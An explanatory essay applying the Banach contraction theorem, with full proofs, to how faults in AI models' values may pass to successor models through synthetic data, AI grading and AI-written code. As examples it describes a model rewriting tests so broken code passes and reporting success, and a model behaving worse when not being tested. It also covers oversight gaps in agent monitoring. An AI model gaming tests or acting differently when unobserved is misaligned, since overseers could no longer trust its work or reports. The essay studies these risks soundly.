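# The Banach contraction theorem and the passing of values from one AI generation to the next

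## How one AI model's values reach the next

The Banach contraction theorem, which the Polish mathematician Stefan Banach published in 1922, gives a condition under which repeating a process leads to a single end point, wherever the process began. Some writers on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, have applied it to the way companies now build AI models. A company that makes a chatbot uses its current model to write practice material for the next one, to mark the next one's answers and to write much of the code that produces it. Successor training means producing a new model with help from an earlier one, through its data, judgements or research decisions. A fault in the earlier model's values can pass to the new one in the same ways, and the theorem bears on what happens to that fault after several generations.

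"Values" here means the dispositions that determine what a model aims at and how it chooses. For example, a model asked to make a faulty program pass its tests can repair the program or rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes, and it can report success either way. Which of these it tends to do over thousands of such tasks is part of its values, but its skill at repairing programs is not. Calling these dispositions values does not imply that the model has feelings or a conscience. They are spread across the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that make up the model, so people can't simply look them up and mostly learn about them by watching what the model does.

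### The channels

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text. People wrote most of that text, but some of it is synthetic, meaning another model generated it. An earlier model can write examples for its successor, such as exam questions with worked answers. It can also clean up human text or remove some of it.

Quintin Pope, summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler from when GPT-4 was new, described how a model could pass on a fault through the last of these jobs. In his example, developers ask a model with a slight bias against some group of people to remove "factually implausible" texts from the training data. The model keeps a few too many hostile texts about the group and discards a few too many favourable ones, and the next model learns from the skewed data. Suppose, to use invented numbers,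 that the model discards one favourable text in ten and no hostile ones. If every later model has the same bias and filters what the last one left, five rounds remove about 41% of the favourable texts. In Pope's account the loss would be faster, because each new model learns a stronger bias than its predecessor had. He expects the same to happen with any mildly held preference or belief, including attitudes to religions and political ideologies.

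After a new model has learned from text, it is trained on feedback. It answers requests, its answers are scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Human raters used to do the scoring, but a model can now do it using a specification, a document in which the laboratory describes how its models should behave. (Anthropic calls its document a constitution; OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec.) The new model produces two answers to the same request, the grading model picks the one that better fits the specification, and training moves the new model towards that answer. Humans write the specification, and its wording can stay the same for years. But a rule such as "be honest and also tactful" leaves open how much tact a given piece of bad news calls for, so that judgement depends on the grading model's own dispositions.

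Pope illustrates this channel with writing style. If early training inclines a model to treat one style as "high quality", the model uses that style when it tries to write well, receives reward for it, and then uses it more. He suggests that this loop may explain why an early version of ChatGPT came to write only one kind of poem.

The remaining channel is research and engineering decisions, such as which experiments to run, which results to trust, which safety tests to apply and how to write the code. Pope tentatively thought this channel less dangerous than the data, mainly because he saw changes to a model's architecture (the layout of the network) as mostly "value neutral". One design may be worse than another at learning a pattern from a few examples, he argued, but there is little reason to expect it to make the model more hostile to users. This argument seems right for architecture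 but applies much less to code that selects training texts or computes the scores, because a model that writes such code also affects the data and the feedback. Pope also reasoned that language models at the time were already good at sorting data but far from human level at AI research, and this reason is much weaker now.

### How much of the work AI did in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase was more than 80% as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing gives more than 90% for September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Some of the apparent rise may come from a change in what is counted. The June figure counts lines merged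 to production, whereas the prospectus, as Infobae points out, does not define a "contribution". Anthropic's leaders had also already given 90% or more for a looser count that included scripts and experimental code.

A more direct measure came in September 2026, when Anthropic rated its AI research and development on a scale by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop), and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels in between. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on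 internal records such as Slack messages. About 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own account the same month. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation as of mid-August. People set the research priorities and still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output.

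Humans have kept an advantage over AI longest in choosing what to do next, and Anthropic has tested this skill. It showed its models the work leading up to 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had gone off on a detour, and a separate Claude judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. However, the human had chosen poorly at these moments, and on 127 others where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The judge was also a Claude, so the experiment is a small example of one model's judgements setting the standard for another.

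All of this comes from the laboratories themselves. According to Infobae, Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that no third party has independently verified several of its operating metrics. The closest thing to an outside check is a study that METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley) released on 5 November 2026, for which Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, again with wide uncertainty, and found that staff used the models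 mainly as assistants. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

None of these numbers measures how much of a model's values reaches its successor. A company could have AI write nearly all its code and still pass on very little of the model's values if that code only kept its servers running. The share of training text and grading that comes from earlier models would matter more. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* lists generating training data and automating evaluations and safety audits among Claude's jobs, but gives no figures for either. Outsiders therefore know that a model's values could reach its successor in these ways, but not to what extent they do.

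### Damping and compounding

An error passed from one generation to the next can, broadly, be damped or compounded. In error damping, each step removes part of the error it receives, so the error fades. In error compounding, each step enlarges the error or passes it on in a way that enlarges it later.

Copying a computer file is the standard example of damping. Every symbol in the file is a 0 or a 1, so a small disturbance gets rounded back to the nearer value, and spare symbols let the machine find and repair the occasional symbol that flips. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long essay on whether advanced AI could hold a society's values fixed for millions of years, relies heavily on this kind of correction. It also proposes ways to stop the AI systems themselves from drifting. An institution could regularly reset its systems to a well-tested state. For hard decisions, it could consult a fresh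 copy with the original values, or put the same question to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and take the majority view.

Majority voting damps errors to the extent that judges make them independently. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five inherited the same fault from a common ancestor, the vote reproduces it. The essay claims only that voting removes drift that is "effectively random", and the bias in Pope's filtering example is not random in that sense.

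Digital correction can keep the wording of a specification exact indefinitely, but training a successor does not copy a model's values. The new model learns its dispositions afresh from data and feedback. *AGI and Lock-in* also acknowledges that if AI systems store their values as humans seem to, scattered over many habits and intuitions, it is hard to be confident that new experience would never shift them. The essay still judges it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. But this is a claim about feasibility, not a forecast, and it assumes roughly human-level AI and ample time and money.

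Mixing old data into training could help preserve a model's values or distort them. A model trained on new tasks tends to lose old skills, so developers often mix a sample of the old data back in. Pope cites a team at Meta that kept nearly all of a model's earlier performance with a 1% sample. A sample of human text might anchor values in a similar way, though the Meta result concerned skills. But if the training process chooses which old examples to keep, and past choices influence later ones, the sample can grow steadily more slanted.

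Anthropic does not claim to know whether misalignment (behaviour at odds with what a model's makers intended) will grow or shrink from one generation to the next. In its June essay the company wrote that the rare misalignment in present models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also wrote that models might turn out well aligned enough to find safety methods people have missed. Human review could damp the growth of misalignment, but Mint reports that Anthropic's offline monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review and that only about 50 of these reach a human. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its amended listing documents, says it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive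 frontier models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

### One round of training as a map

As a simplification, we can treat the complete set of a model's values as a single point, v, in a space where nearby points stand for similar values. One round of successor training is then a function T, the transmission map, which takes the values of one generation to the values of the next. If the first model has values v, its successor has T(v), the one after that has T(T(v)), and so on. T represents the laboratory's whole process for turning an old model into a new one. It includes all the channels together, along with everything people contribute, including the specification, the human-written text, the safety tests and any decision to discard a bad model and train again.

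Suppose two versions of the first model are identical except that one has a small fault, and both go through the same training. The difference between their successors may be smaller than the original difference, the same size, or larger. If every round multiplies the difference by 0.9, about 35% of it remains after ten generations and about 4% after thirty. If every round multiplies it by 1.1, it grows to 2.6 times its original size after ten generations and more than 17 times after thirty. If the multiplier is exactly 1, the difference persists. Two multipliers that are hard to tell apart in a single round can therefore lead to opposite outcomes over many generations. The multiplier need not be the same everywhere. For example, a small fault might fade while a large one grew, in which case only models starting within some region (a "basin of attraction") would be drawn back.

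Two lineages of AI models can converge on values that their designers would reject, so a shrinking difference between the lineages does not by itself mean that the models are approaching the values people want them to have.

The idealisation leaves a lot out. Successors are usually more capable than their predecessors, and the same dispositions can lead to different acts in a model that has more options. Laboratories use several models at once, and those models also learn from text that other companies' models have put on the web, so a real model has many parents. Training also begins from random numbers, so two runs with the same parents and the same recipe give slightly different results, whereas T gives exactly one result for each input.

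People use a contraction theorem here because it lets them draw conclusions about an endless line of models from one round of training. If a round of training, T, shrinks the difference between any two sets of values by at least some fixed proportion, and the space of values meets certain conditions, the values of successive models converge to a single point. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, for one, has based arguments for stable AI goals on this result.

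## The contraction mapping theorem and its proof

Suppose that a model has only one value and that a single number, v, measures it. The number might record how far a model softens bad news, with higher numbers for more softening. Each new model takes this trait partly from its predecessor, with a weight of 80%, and partly from a specification that calls for 0.5, with a weight of 20%. The transmission map is then

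T(v) = 0.8v + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8v + 0.1

If the first model is at v = 2, its successors are at 1.7, 1.46, 1.268 and so on, moving towards 0.5. A model at 0.5 would have a successor at 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, so 0.5 is a fixed point of T. This is the number in the specification, which may not be the number people would want.

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides of the formula shows what happens to the gap between a model and the fixed point:

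T(v) − 0.5 = 0.8(v − 0.5)

Each model's gap is 80% of its predecessor's. The first model's gap is 1.5, so after n generations the gap is 1.5 × 0.8ⁿ. After ten generations it is about 0.16. The gap first falls below 1% of its original size after 21 generations, because 0.8²⁰ is about 0.0115 and 0.8²¹ is about 0.0092. A lineage that began at −1 would approach 0.5 from below at the same rate.

The gap shrinks geometrically, meaning by a fixed proportion at every step. The number of generations it takes to fall below 1% of its original size depends heavily on the multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.8, it takes 21 generations. It would take 7 with 0.5, 44 with 0.9, and 459 with 0.99. A laboratory that produced two generations a year would need more than ten years to produce 21.

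In this example, school algebra is enough to find the fixed point. The contraction mapping theorem, also called Banach's theorem, leads to the same conclusions when T is too complicated to solve for a fixed point, or even to write down. Its conditions concern distances between points, so stating it requires a few definitions.

### Distances, limits and contractions

A metric space is a set of points together with a metric d, which gives every pair of points x and y a distance d(x, y) that is never negative. The distance is zero exactly when x and y are the same point, and the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. Going through a third point is never shorter than going directly, so d(x, z) is at most d(x, y) + d(y, z). This last condition is called the triangle inequality, and the proof uses it repeatedly. On the real line, the usual metric is the size of the difference between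 two numbers, so d(2, 0.5) = 1.5. Driving distance in a town with one-way streets is not a metric, because the way back can be longer than the way there.

A sequence of points converges to a limit if, for any positive number you choose, the distance between the points and the limit eventually falls below that number and stays below it. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on converges to 0.

To check convergence directly, you have to know the limit already, but you can check whether a sequence is Cauchy without knowing it. A sequence is Cauchy if, for any positive distance, there is a point after which every two members are closer together than that. For example, in the sequence of decimal approximations to the square root of 2, which begins 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, any two members from 1.414 onwards are less than 0.001 apart.

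The definition covers every pair of later members, not just neighbours. In the sequence 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, the steps shrink towards zero, but the total grows without limit. Similarly, a line of AI models could change less with each generation and still never settle.

A metric space is complete if every Cauchy sequence in it converges to a point in the space. The real line is complete. Any interval that includes both its end points is also complete, by a more general result in Trinity College Dublin's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem*. The set of fractions is not complete, because the sequence of fractions 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, ... converges to the square root of 2, which is not a fraction.

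The Lipschitz constant of a map T is the smallest number k such that d(T(x), T(y)) is at most k times d(x, y) for every pair of points. Tripling every number has a Lipschitz constant of 3, and adding 1 to every number has a constant of 1, since it leaves all distances as they were. For the example above,

|T(x) − T(y)| = |0.8x + 0.1 − 0.8y − 0.1| = 0.8|x − y|

so the constant is 0.8. A contraction is a map from a metric space to itself whose Lipschitz constant is below 1.

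### The statement and where it came from

Let X be a non-empty complete metric space with metric d, and let T be a map that takes every point of X to a point of X. Suppose that there is a single number k, at least 0 and less than 1, such that

d(T(x), T(y)) ≤ k · d(x, y)

for every pair of points x and y in X. Then:

- T has a fixed point v*, so that T(v*) = v*.
- T has no other fixed point.
- From any starting point v₀ in X, the sequence v₀, v₁ = T(v₀), v₂ = T(v₁) and so on converges to v*.

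The same k has to work for every pair of points. A map can bring every two points closer together and still fail this condition if the ratio of the new distance to the old can be arbitrarily close to 1.

The idea of solving a problem by repeating a step is older than Banach. Many equations can be written as v = T(v), so that a solution is a fixed point of T. Émile Picard used this method in 1890 to prove that a large class of differential equations have solutions. According to Keith Conrad's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem*, Joseph Liouville had already used the basic idea in a special case in 1837. In Picard's method, each point is a function. For example, to find a function that equals its own rate of change and has the value 1 at time 0, start with the constant function 1, then repeatedly integrate from 0 and add 1. This gives 1, 1 + t, 1 + t + t²/2 and so on, which converge to the exponential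 function.

Banach saw that the argument relied on very few properties of functions. He presented the theorem in his doctoral thesis at the university in Lvov (now Lviv, in Ukraine) in June 1920 and published it in *Sur les opérations dans les ensembles abstraits* (1922), whose stated aim was to prove theorems valid for various spaces of functions at once. *The Banach Fixed Point Theorem* (Jachymski, Jóźwik and Terepeta, 2024) explains how his version differs from the modern one. His version covers complete spaces in which one can add points together and multiply them by numbers, now called Banach spaces. It also lists the continuity of T as a separate condition, although every contraction is continuous. In 1930 Renato Caccioppoli, working independently, proved the result for complete metric spaces in general. That version is easier to apply to the values of AI models, because it doesn't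 require defining what it means to add one set of values to another.

In 1909, before Banach's theorem, Luitzen Brouwer proved that any continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point fixed. But Brouwer's theorem does not give a way to find that point, and repeating the map may never lead there. For example, a quarter-turn of a disc fixes the centre, but repeating it moves every other point round in a circle for ever. Banach's condition on T is much stronger than continuity, and it guarantees that there is only one fixed point and that repeating T leads to it.

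### The proof

Since X is not empty, we can choose any point v₀ in X. Applying T repeatedly gives v₁ = T(v₀), v₂ = T(v₁), and so on. The sequence never ends, because T maps every point of X to a point of X.

**The steps shrink.** Let s be the length of the first step, d(v₀, v₁). The points v₁ and v₂ are the results of applying T to v₀ and v₁, so the contraction condition gives d(v₁, v₂) ≤ k · s. Applying it again gives d(v₂, v₃) ≤ k² · s, and in general

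d(vₙ, vₙ₊₁) ≤ kⁿ · s

In the example, the first step runs from 2 to 1.7, so s is 0.3. The next three steps are 0.24, 0.192 and 0.1536, each 80% of the one before.

**The sequence is Cauchy.** Small steps are not enough by themselves, so the proof has to limit the distance between any two later points, vₙ and vₘ, where m is larger than n. By the triangle inequality, this distance is at most the sum of all the steps between them:

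d(vₙ, vₘ) ≤ (kⁿ + kⁿ⁺¹ + ... + kᵐ⁻¹) · s

The sum in brackets is no larger than kⁿ(1 + k + k² + ...), continued for ever. Because k is below 1, the endless sum 1 + k + k² + ... has a finite total. If the total is S, then multiplying every term by k removes the leading 1, so kS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − k). Therefore

d(vₙ, vₘ) ≤ kⁿ/(1 − k) · s

The right-hand side does not depend on m, and it falls towards zero as n grows. So for any positive distance, there is a place in the sequence beyond which all the points lie within that distance of one another, which is the definition of a Cauchy sequence. With k = 0.8, S is 5, and all the lineage's steps add up to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, which is the distance from 2 to 0.5.

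The sequence is Cauchy and X is complete, so the sequence converges to some point v* in X. This is the only place where the proof uses completeness. Without it, the terms could get arbitrarily close to one another without converging to any point in X.

**The limit is a fixed point.** By the contraction condition, d(T(vₙ), T(v*)) is at most k · d(vₙ, v*), which goes to zero, so the sequence T(v₀), T(v₁), T(v₂), … converges to T(v*). Since T(vₙ) = vₙ₊₁, this is the original sequence without its first member, so it also converges to v*. A sequence cannot have two different limits, because by the triangle inequality its later members cannot be arbitrarily close to both. Therefore T(v*) = v*.

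**There is no other fixed point.** Suppose that w is also a fixed point. Then

d(v*, w) = d(T(v*), T(w)) ≤ k · d(v*, w)

If v* and w were different points, the distance between them would be positive, and dividing by it would give 1 ≤ k. But k is less than 1, so w and v* are the same point. This argument does not use completeness, so a contraction on any metric space has at most one fixed point. The proof uses completeness only to show that a fixed point exists.

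Since v₀ can be any point of X and the fixed point is unique, the sequence converges to the same fixed point from every starting point. In the example, lineages that begin at 2, −1 and one million all approach 0.5, though the last takes far more generations to get near it.

Richard Palais published a shorter route to the same result in 2007, which Jachymski and colleagues describe in their survey. It begins with an inequality that holds for any two points x and y:

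d(x, y) ≤ (d(x, T(x)) + d(y, T(y)))/(1 − k)

It follows from the triangle inequality along the path from x to T(x) to T(y) to y. The middle step is at most k · d(x, y), and moving that term to the other side gives the result. If two models each have a successor with nearly the same values as their own, the two models must have similar values to each other. In the example, any two numbers that T moves by at most 0.01 are no more than 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 apart. T does not move fixed points, so the distance between any two of them is zero. Substituting vₙ and vₘ for x and y also shows that the sequence is Cauchy, without summing an infinite series.

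### Two bounds on the remaining distance

The proof also gives a limit on how far the sequence still has to go. In the inequality for vₙ and vₘ, let m grow without end, so that vₘ approaches v*. The result is a bound that depends only on k and the first step:

d(vₙ, v*) ≤ kⁿ/(1 − k) · d(v₀, v₁)

Another bound uses the latest step in place of the first. Applying T brings the sequence closer to v* by at least the factor k, so d(vₙ, v*) ≤ k · d(vₙ₋₁, v*). By the triangle inequality, d(vₙ₋₁, v*) is at most d(vₙ₋₁, vₙ) + d(vₙ, v*). Putting the two together gives

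d(vₙ, v*) ≤ k · d(vₙ₋₁, vₙ) + k · d(vₙ, v*)

and collecting the terms in d(vₙ, v*) on the left gives

d(vₙ, v*) ≤ k/(1 − k) · d(vₙ₋₁, vₙ)

Both bounds are exact in the running example. After three generations, the first-step bound is 0.8³/0.2 × 0.3 = 0.768. The latest step, from 1.46 to 1.268, is 0.192, so the latest-step bound is 4 × 0.192 = 0.768. The true gap, 1.268 − 0.5, is also 0.768. Conrad uses straight-line maps like this one to show that no bound of this kind could be tighter in general.

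For other maps the two bounds can differ a great deal. If you enter 0 on a calculator set to radians and press the cosine key repeatedly, the display settles near 0.739. Cosine maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself and is a contraction there, with k about 0.8415. Conrad calculates that guaranteeing an error below 0.001 takes 51 presses by the first-step bound but only 22 by the latest-step bound. The bounds differ because k describes the worst case over the whole interval. Near 0.739, cosine multiplies small distances by only about 0.67, so the sequence converges faster than k suggests. Only the latest-step bound reflects this, because it uses the length of the most recent step, which shrinks faster than k requires.

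*Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and Applications*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, points out that the bounds therefore have different uses. The first-step bound helps with planning because it gives the number of repetitions that will certainly be enough, while the latest-step bound is for checking progress along the way.

Both bounds can be calculated without knowing v*. If people knew k and could measure the distance between the values of two successive models, they could work out how far, at most, the latest model is from v*. Suppose the latest model differs from its predecessor by 0.01. If k is 0.5, the latest model is at most 0.01 from v*, and if k is 0.8, it is at most 0.04 away. But if k is 0.99, the multiplier k/(1 − k) is 99, and the model could still be 0.99 away. A small change between one model and the next is therefore weak evidence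 that values have almost settled, unless there is good reason to think k is well below 1.

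## A complete metric space of values

Banach's theorem applies to a space of points with a metric, so applying it to the values of AI models requires deciding what counts as a point and how to measure the distance between two points. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, assumes that a metric on possible goals exists. Constructing one shows which of the theorem's conditions are hard to meet.

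### A limit missing from the space

Let the space be all the numbers above 0 and up to 1, with the usual distance, and let T(x) = x/2. T maps the space into itself and halves every distance, so it is a contraction with k = 1/2. But x/2 = x only when x = 0, which is not in the space, so T has no fixed point. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is Cauchy but has no limit in the space. Completeness is the only condition of the theorem that fails here, and adding 0 to the space restores it.

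Suppose each generation of models halves the probability of rewriting the tests when it should repair the program. The softmax function, which language models use to compute probabilities, gives every possible next word a probability above zero, at least in exact arithmetic. The lineage would therefore approach a model that never rewrites the tests without ever reaching it. This would matter little in practice, since even a probability that started at 1 would be below 0.1% after ten generations.

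A single missing point can leave a contraction without a fixed point. Elekes (2011), in *On a converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem*, proves that if a set in ordinary space contains all of a straight segment except one end point, some contraction on the set has no fixed point. Points can also be missing from the middle. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) uses the map T(x) = (1 − x²)/2 on the fractions from 0.3 to 0.6, where k is 0.6. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.375, then about 0.430, then about 0.408, approaching √2 − 1, which is not a fraction.

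Completeness is sufficient for a fixed point but not necessary. Elekes discusses the graph of sin(1/x) for x above 0 and up to 1, a curve that oscillates faster and faster towards its left end, where its limit points are missing. Every contraction on this curve still has a fixed point. A contraction shrinks the waves near the missing points too much for them to cover full-height waves, so its outputs stay away from those points.

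### Candidate spaces

The most literal choice is to treat a model as its list of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weight lists for one architecture form a finite-dimensional space, which is complete under the usual distances. Any closed subset, meaning one that contains the limits of all its convergent sequences, is also complete. For example, the lists in which every weight lies between −100 and 100, inclusive, form a complete space.

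Distance between weights is a poor guide to distance between values. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes many weights but none of the model's answers. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves more generally that even when two networks compute almost the same function, it is usually impossible to find weights for the two functions that are close together.

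The distance could instead be the average gap between the two networks' outputs. This fits values better, but the space is no longer complete. Take a tiny network that receives a danger score x between −1 and 1 and refuses a request with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where w is a weight. As w grows, the network approaches a sharp rule of always refusing when x is above 0 and never refusing when it is below. The average gap from that rule is about 0.07 at w = 10 and 0.0007 at w = 1,000, but no finite weight produces the jump at 0. Petersen and colleagues show that there are missing limits like this for every kind of neuron in practical use. They also prove that the space is complete if all the weights stay within a fixed bound, because the networks can then compute every limit of their functions.

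Another candidate is the probability distribution over a model's answers to a prompt. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers. If one model repairs the program 90% of the time and rewrites the tests 10% of the time, and for another model the figures are 80% and 20%, the distance is 0.1. Wasserstein distance also takes account of how different the answers are. It considers every way of moving probability to turn one distribution into the other, adds up the amount moved times the distance it moves, and takes the smallest total. Suppose that gentle, plain and blunt ways of giving bad news sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a scale. A model that is always gentle is at total variation distance 1 from both a model that is always plain and one that is always blunt, but its Wasserstein distances from them are 1 and 2.

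Both metrics give complete spaces. *On the Wasserstein distance and the Dobrushin uniqueness theorem* (2023) proves that if the space of outcomes is complete, so is the space of distributions over it that have a finite average distance from some point. *Analysis on spaces of measures* (2026) states the same for a whole family of Wasserstein distances, which differ in how heavily they penalise long moves. Total variation is the special case in which any two different answers are at distance 1. A Cauchy sequence of answers must then eventually become constant, so the outcome space is complete. The space also remains complete if the metric is extended to many prompts by taking the largest distance over a fixed list of them. Goertzel suggests both metrics for distributions over the states of a whole AI system.

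The complete space contains every distribution, including the one that gives rewriting the tests zero probability. T must therefore be defined even for distributions that no actual model has. It is defined for them if the old model influences the new one only through its answers, since the training process could then start from any distribution of answers.

Goals written as programs show how much depends on the metric. Suppose a goal is a program that reads a description of an outcome and returns a score, and the distance between two programs is the number of single-symbol edits needed to turn one into the other. All distances are then whole numbers, so every Cauchy sequence eventually stops changing and the space is complete. But it is useless for modelling how values pass between generations. A contraction must send two programs one edit apart to programs less than one edit apart, so it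 sends both to the same program. Any string of symbols can be turned into any other by a chain of single edits, so if the space includes all strings, every contraction on it sends every goal to the same successor.

It makes more sense to define the distance between two goals as the largest difference between the scores they give any outcome. But the space of programs is then incomplete. Suppose we number all possible programs and write a binary fraction whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. It follows from Alan Turing's work in 1936 that no program can compute all the digits, though a program can store the first million. Now take a sequence of goals that differ only in the score they give one outcome, where the nth goal's score is the first n digits of the fraction. This is a Cauchy sequence, but no program computes its limit. When Goertzel first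 sketched his argument, he remarked that making goal space complete probably requires admitting some uncomputable goals, which only an infinitely long program could compute, and that ordinary computers could then only approximate the fixed point.

His caution about the fixed point may be unnecessary. If a program could carry out T, turning the code for one goal into the code for the next, a lineage that began with a computable goal would converge to a computable one, even though the space also contains uncomputable goals. The first-step bound gives the number of repetitions needed for any chosen accuracy, so a program could calculate the limit to that accuracy.

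### Finite sets of models

A computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits, so there are only finitely many models of a given size. Every finite metric space is complete, because there is a smallest distance between different points, and a Cauchy sequence becomes constant once its members are closer together than that.

For the same reason, a contraction on a finite set reaches its fixed point exactly. After n steps, the distance from v* is at most kⁿ times the initial distance, and once that bound falls below the smallest distance between distinct points in the set, the distance must be zero. Suppose only four models are possible, at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on some scale of harshness, and T sends 7 to 3, 3 to 1, 1 to 0 and 0 to itself. This is a contraction with k = 1/2, and a lineage that begins at 7 reaches 0 after three generations and stays there.

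Rounding can turn a contraction into a map that isn't one. The earlier example, T(v) = 0.8v + 0.1, has one fixed point, at 0.5. If every result is rounded to two decimal places, a lineage that starts at 2 stops at 0.52, because 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.1 = 0.516, which rounds back to 0.52. One that starts at −1 stops at 0.48. The rounded map has five fixed points, 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The space is still complete, but the theorem no longer applies because the map leaves neighbours such as 0.50 and 0.51 the same distance apart. With fine rounding the lineages still end close together, so the failure matters little here.

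### Different values at distance zero

A distance based on tests can be zero between two different points, which a metric does not allow. If the distance compares answers to a fixed list of questions, two models that answer all of them alike are at distance zero, however differently they behave elsewhere. A distance that allows this but otherwise obeys the rules for a metric is a pseudometric.

Sometimes people want two different reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour in training, to have distance zero. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a pseudometric and proves that it gives equivalent reward functions distance zero. Doubling every reward, for example, produces an equivalent function because it does not change which behaviour is best. *STARC* (2023) likewise standardises reward functions before measuring the distance between them, because two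 different functions can rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

The theorem survives if all points at distance zero from one another count as one point. If the resulting space is complete, a contraction has exactly one fixed group, and every lineage converges to it. Inside the group, anything can happen. Suppose that a model has two traits: a, which the tests measure, and b, a tendency to behave worse when nobody is testing, which they miss. Let a successor have

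a′ = 0.8a + 0.1 and b′ = 2b

The distance depends only on a, so T is a contraction with k = 0.8, and a converges to 0.5 in every lineage. Over 21 generations, b grows from 0.01 to more than 20,000, while the gap in a nearly disappears.

The contraction condition does rule out some hidden differences. If two models are at distance zero, their successors must also be at distance zero, since k × 0 = 0. So if b affected the next generation's measured trait, say through a′ = 0.8a + 0.1 + 0.1b, two models with the same a and different b would have measurably different successors, and no value of k would satisfy the condition. A laboratory could look for this by training successors from two models that its tests can't tell apart and running the same tests on the successors. A difference would refute the claim of contraction, but this method can't detect traits that stay hidden in every generation.

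Evidence from current models suggests that such blind spots are a practical concern. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being evaluated, a finite set of behavioural tests can fit several different accounts of its real dispositions. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested four mainstream models on the same items, both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out in a software environment, and found that the same model could show very different values in the two formats. A distance based on questionnaire answers could therefore be small even between two models that act very differently.

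### Successors that fall outside the space

T must also map every point of the space to a point in the same space. The interval from 1 to 2 is complete, and the map T(v) = 0.8v + 0.1 shrinks all distances on it by the same factor. But a lineage that starts at 2 leaves the interval at the fifth successor, whose value is about 0.99, and the interval contains no fixed point. On the interval from 0 to 1, the same map gives only results between 0.1 and 0.9, so the theorem applies.

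AI models can leave the space more drastically when a successor is larger. If the points are the weight lists of one architecture, the successor's weights are not a point in the space, and T(T(v)) is undefined. One repair is to put lists of every length into a single space and pad the short ones with zeros. Completeness then fails again, because the lists (1), (1, 1/2), (1, 1/2, 1/4), ... get closer together as they grow longer, and their limit is an infinitely long list. Adding infinite lists restores completeness, but the distances still mean little unless each position in the list has the same role in both architectures.

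Behaviour provides a better common space, because models of any size or architecture can answer the same questions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models and placed the results in a space with ten dimensions, one for each basic human value in a standard psychological theory, such as power or tradition. Each model is a distribution in this space, because its answers vary when the same question is repeated. They compared these distributions using a Wasserstein distance and found that most of the models were further from every country's population than any two countries were from each other. But their version of the distance depends only on the averages and spread of the answers, so models that match on both are at distance zero even if their distributions have different shapes.

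New concepts are harder to accommodate than new architectures. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal refers to parts of its picture of the world, such as the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces that picture with one based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the old goal may no longer mean anything definite. De Blanc proposes translating states of the new picture into states of the old one, choosing the translation that lets each picture predict the other as accurately as possible.

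De Blanc tried his method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions and then learns that there are five. The best translation in ten runs matched the two right-hand ends, so the goal carried over as expected. But translating the second of the four positions into the five-position model and back returned the same position only about 85% of the time, so a goal about that position would have carried over less exactly. He calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally practical for large models of the world.

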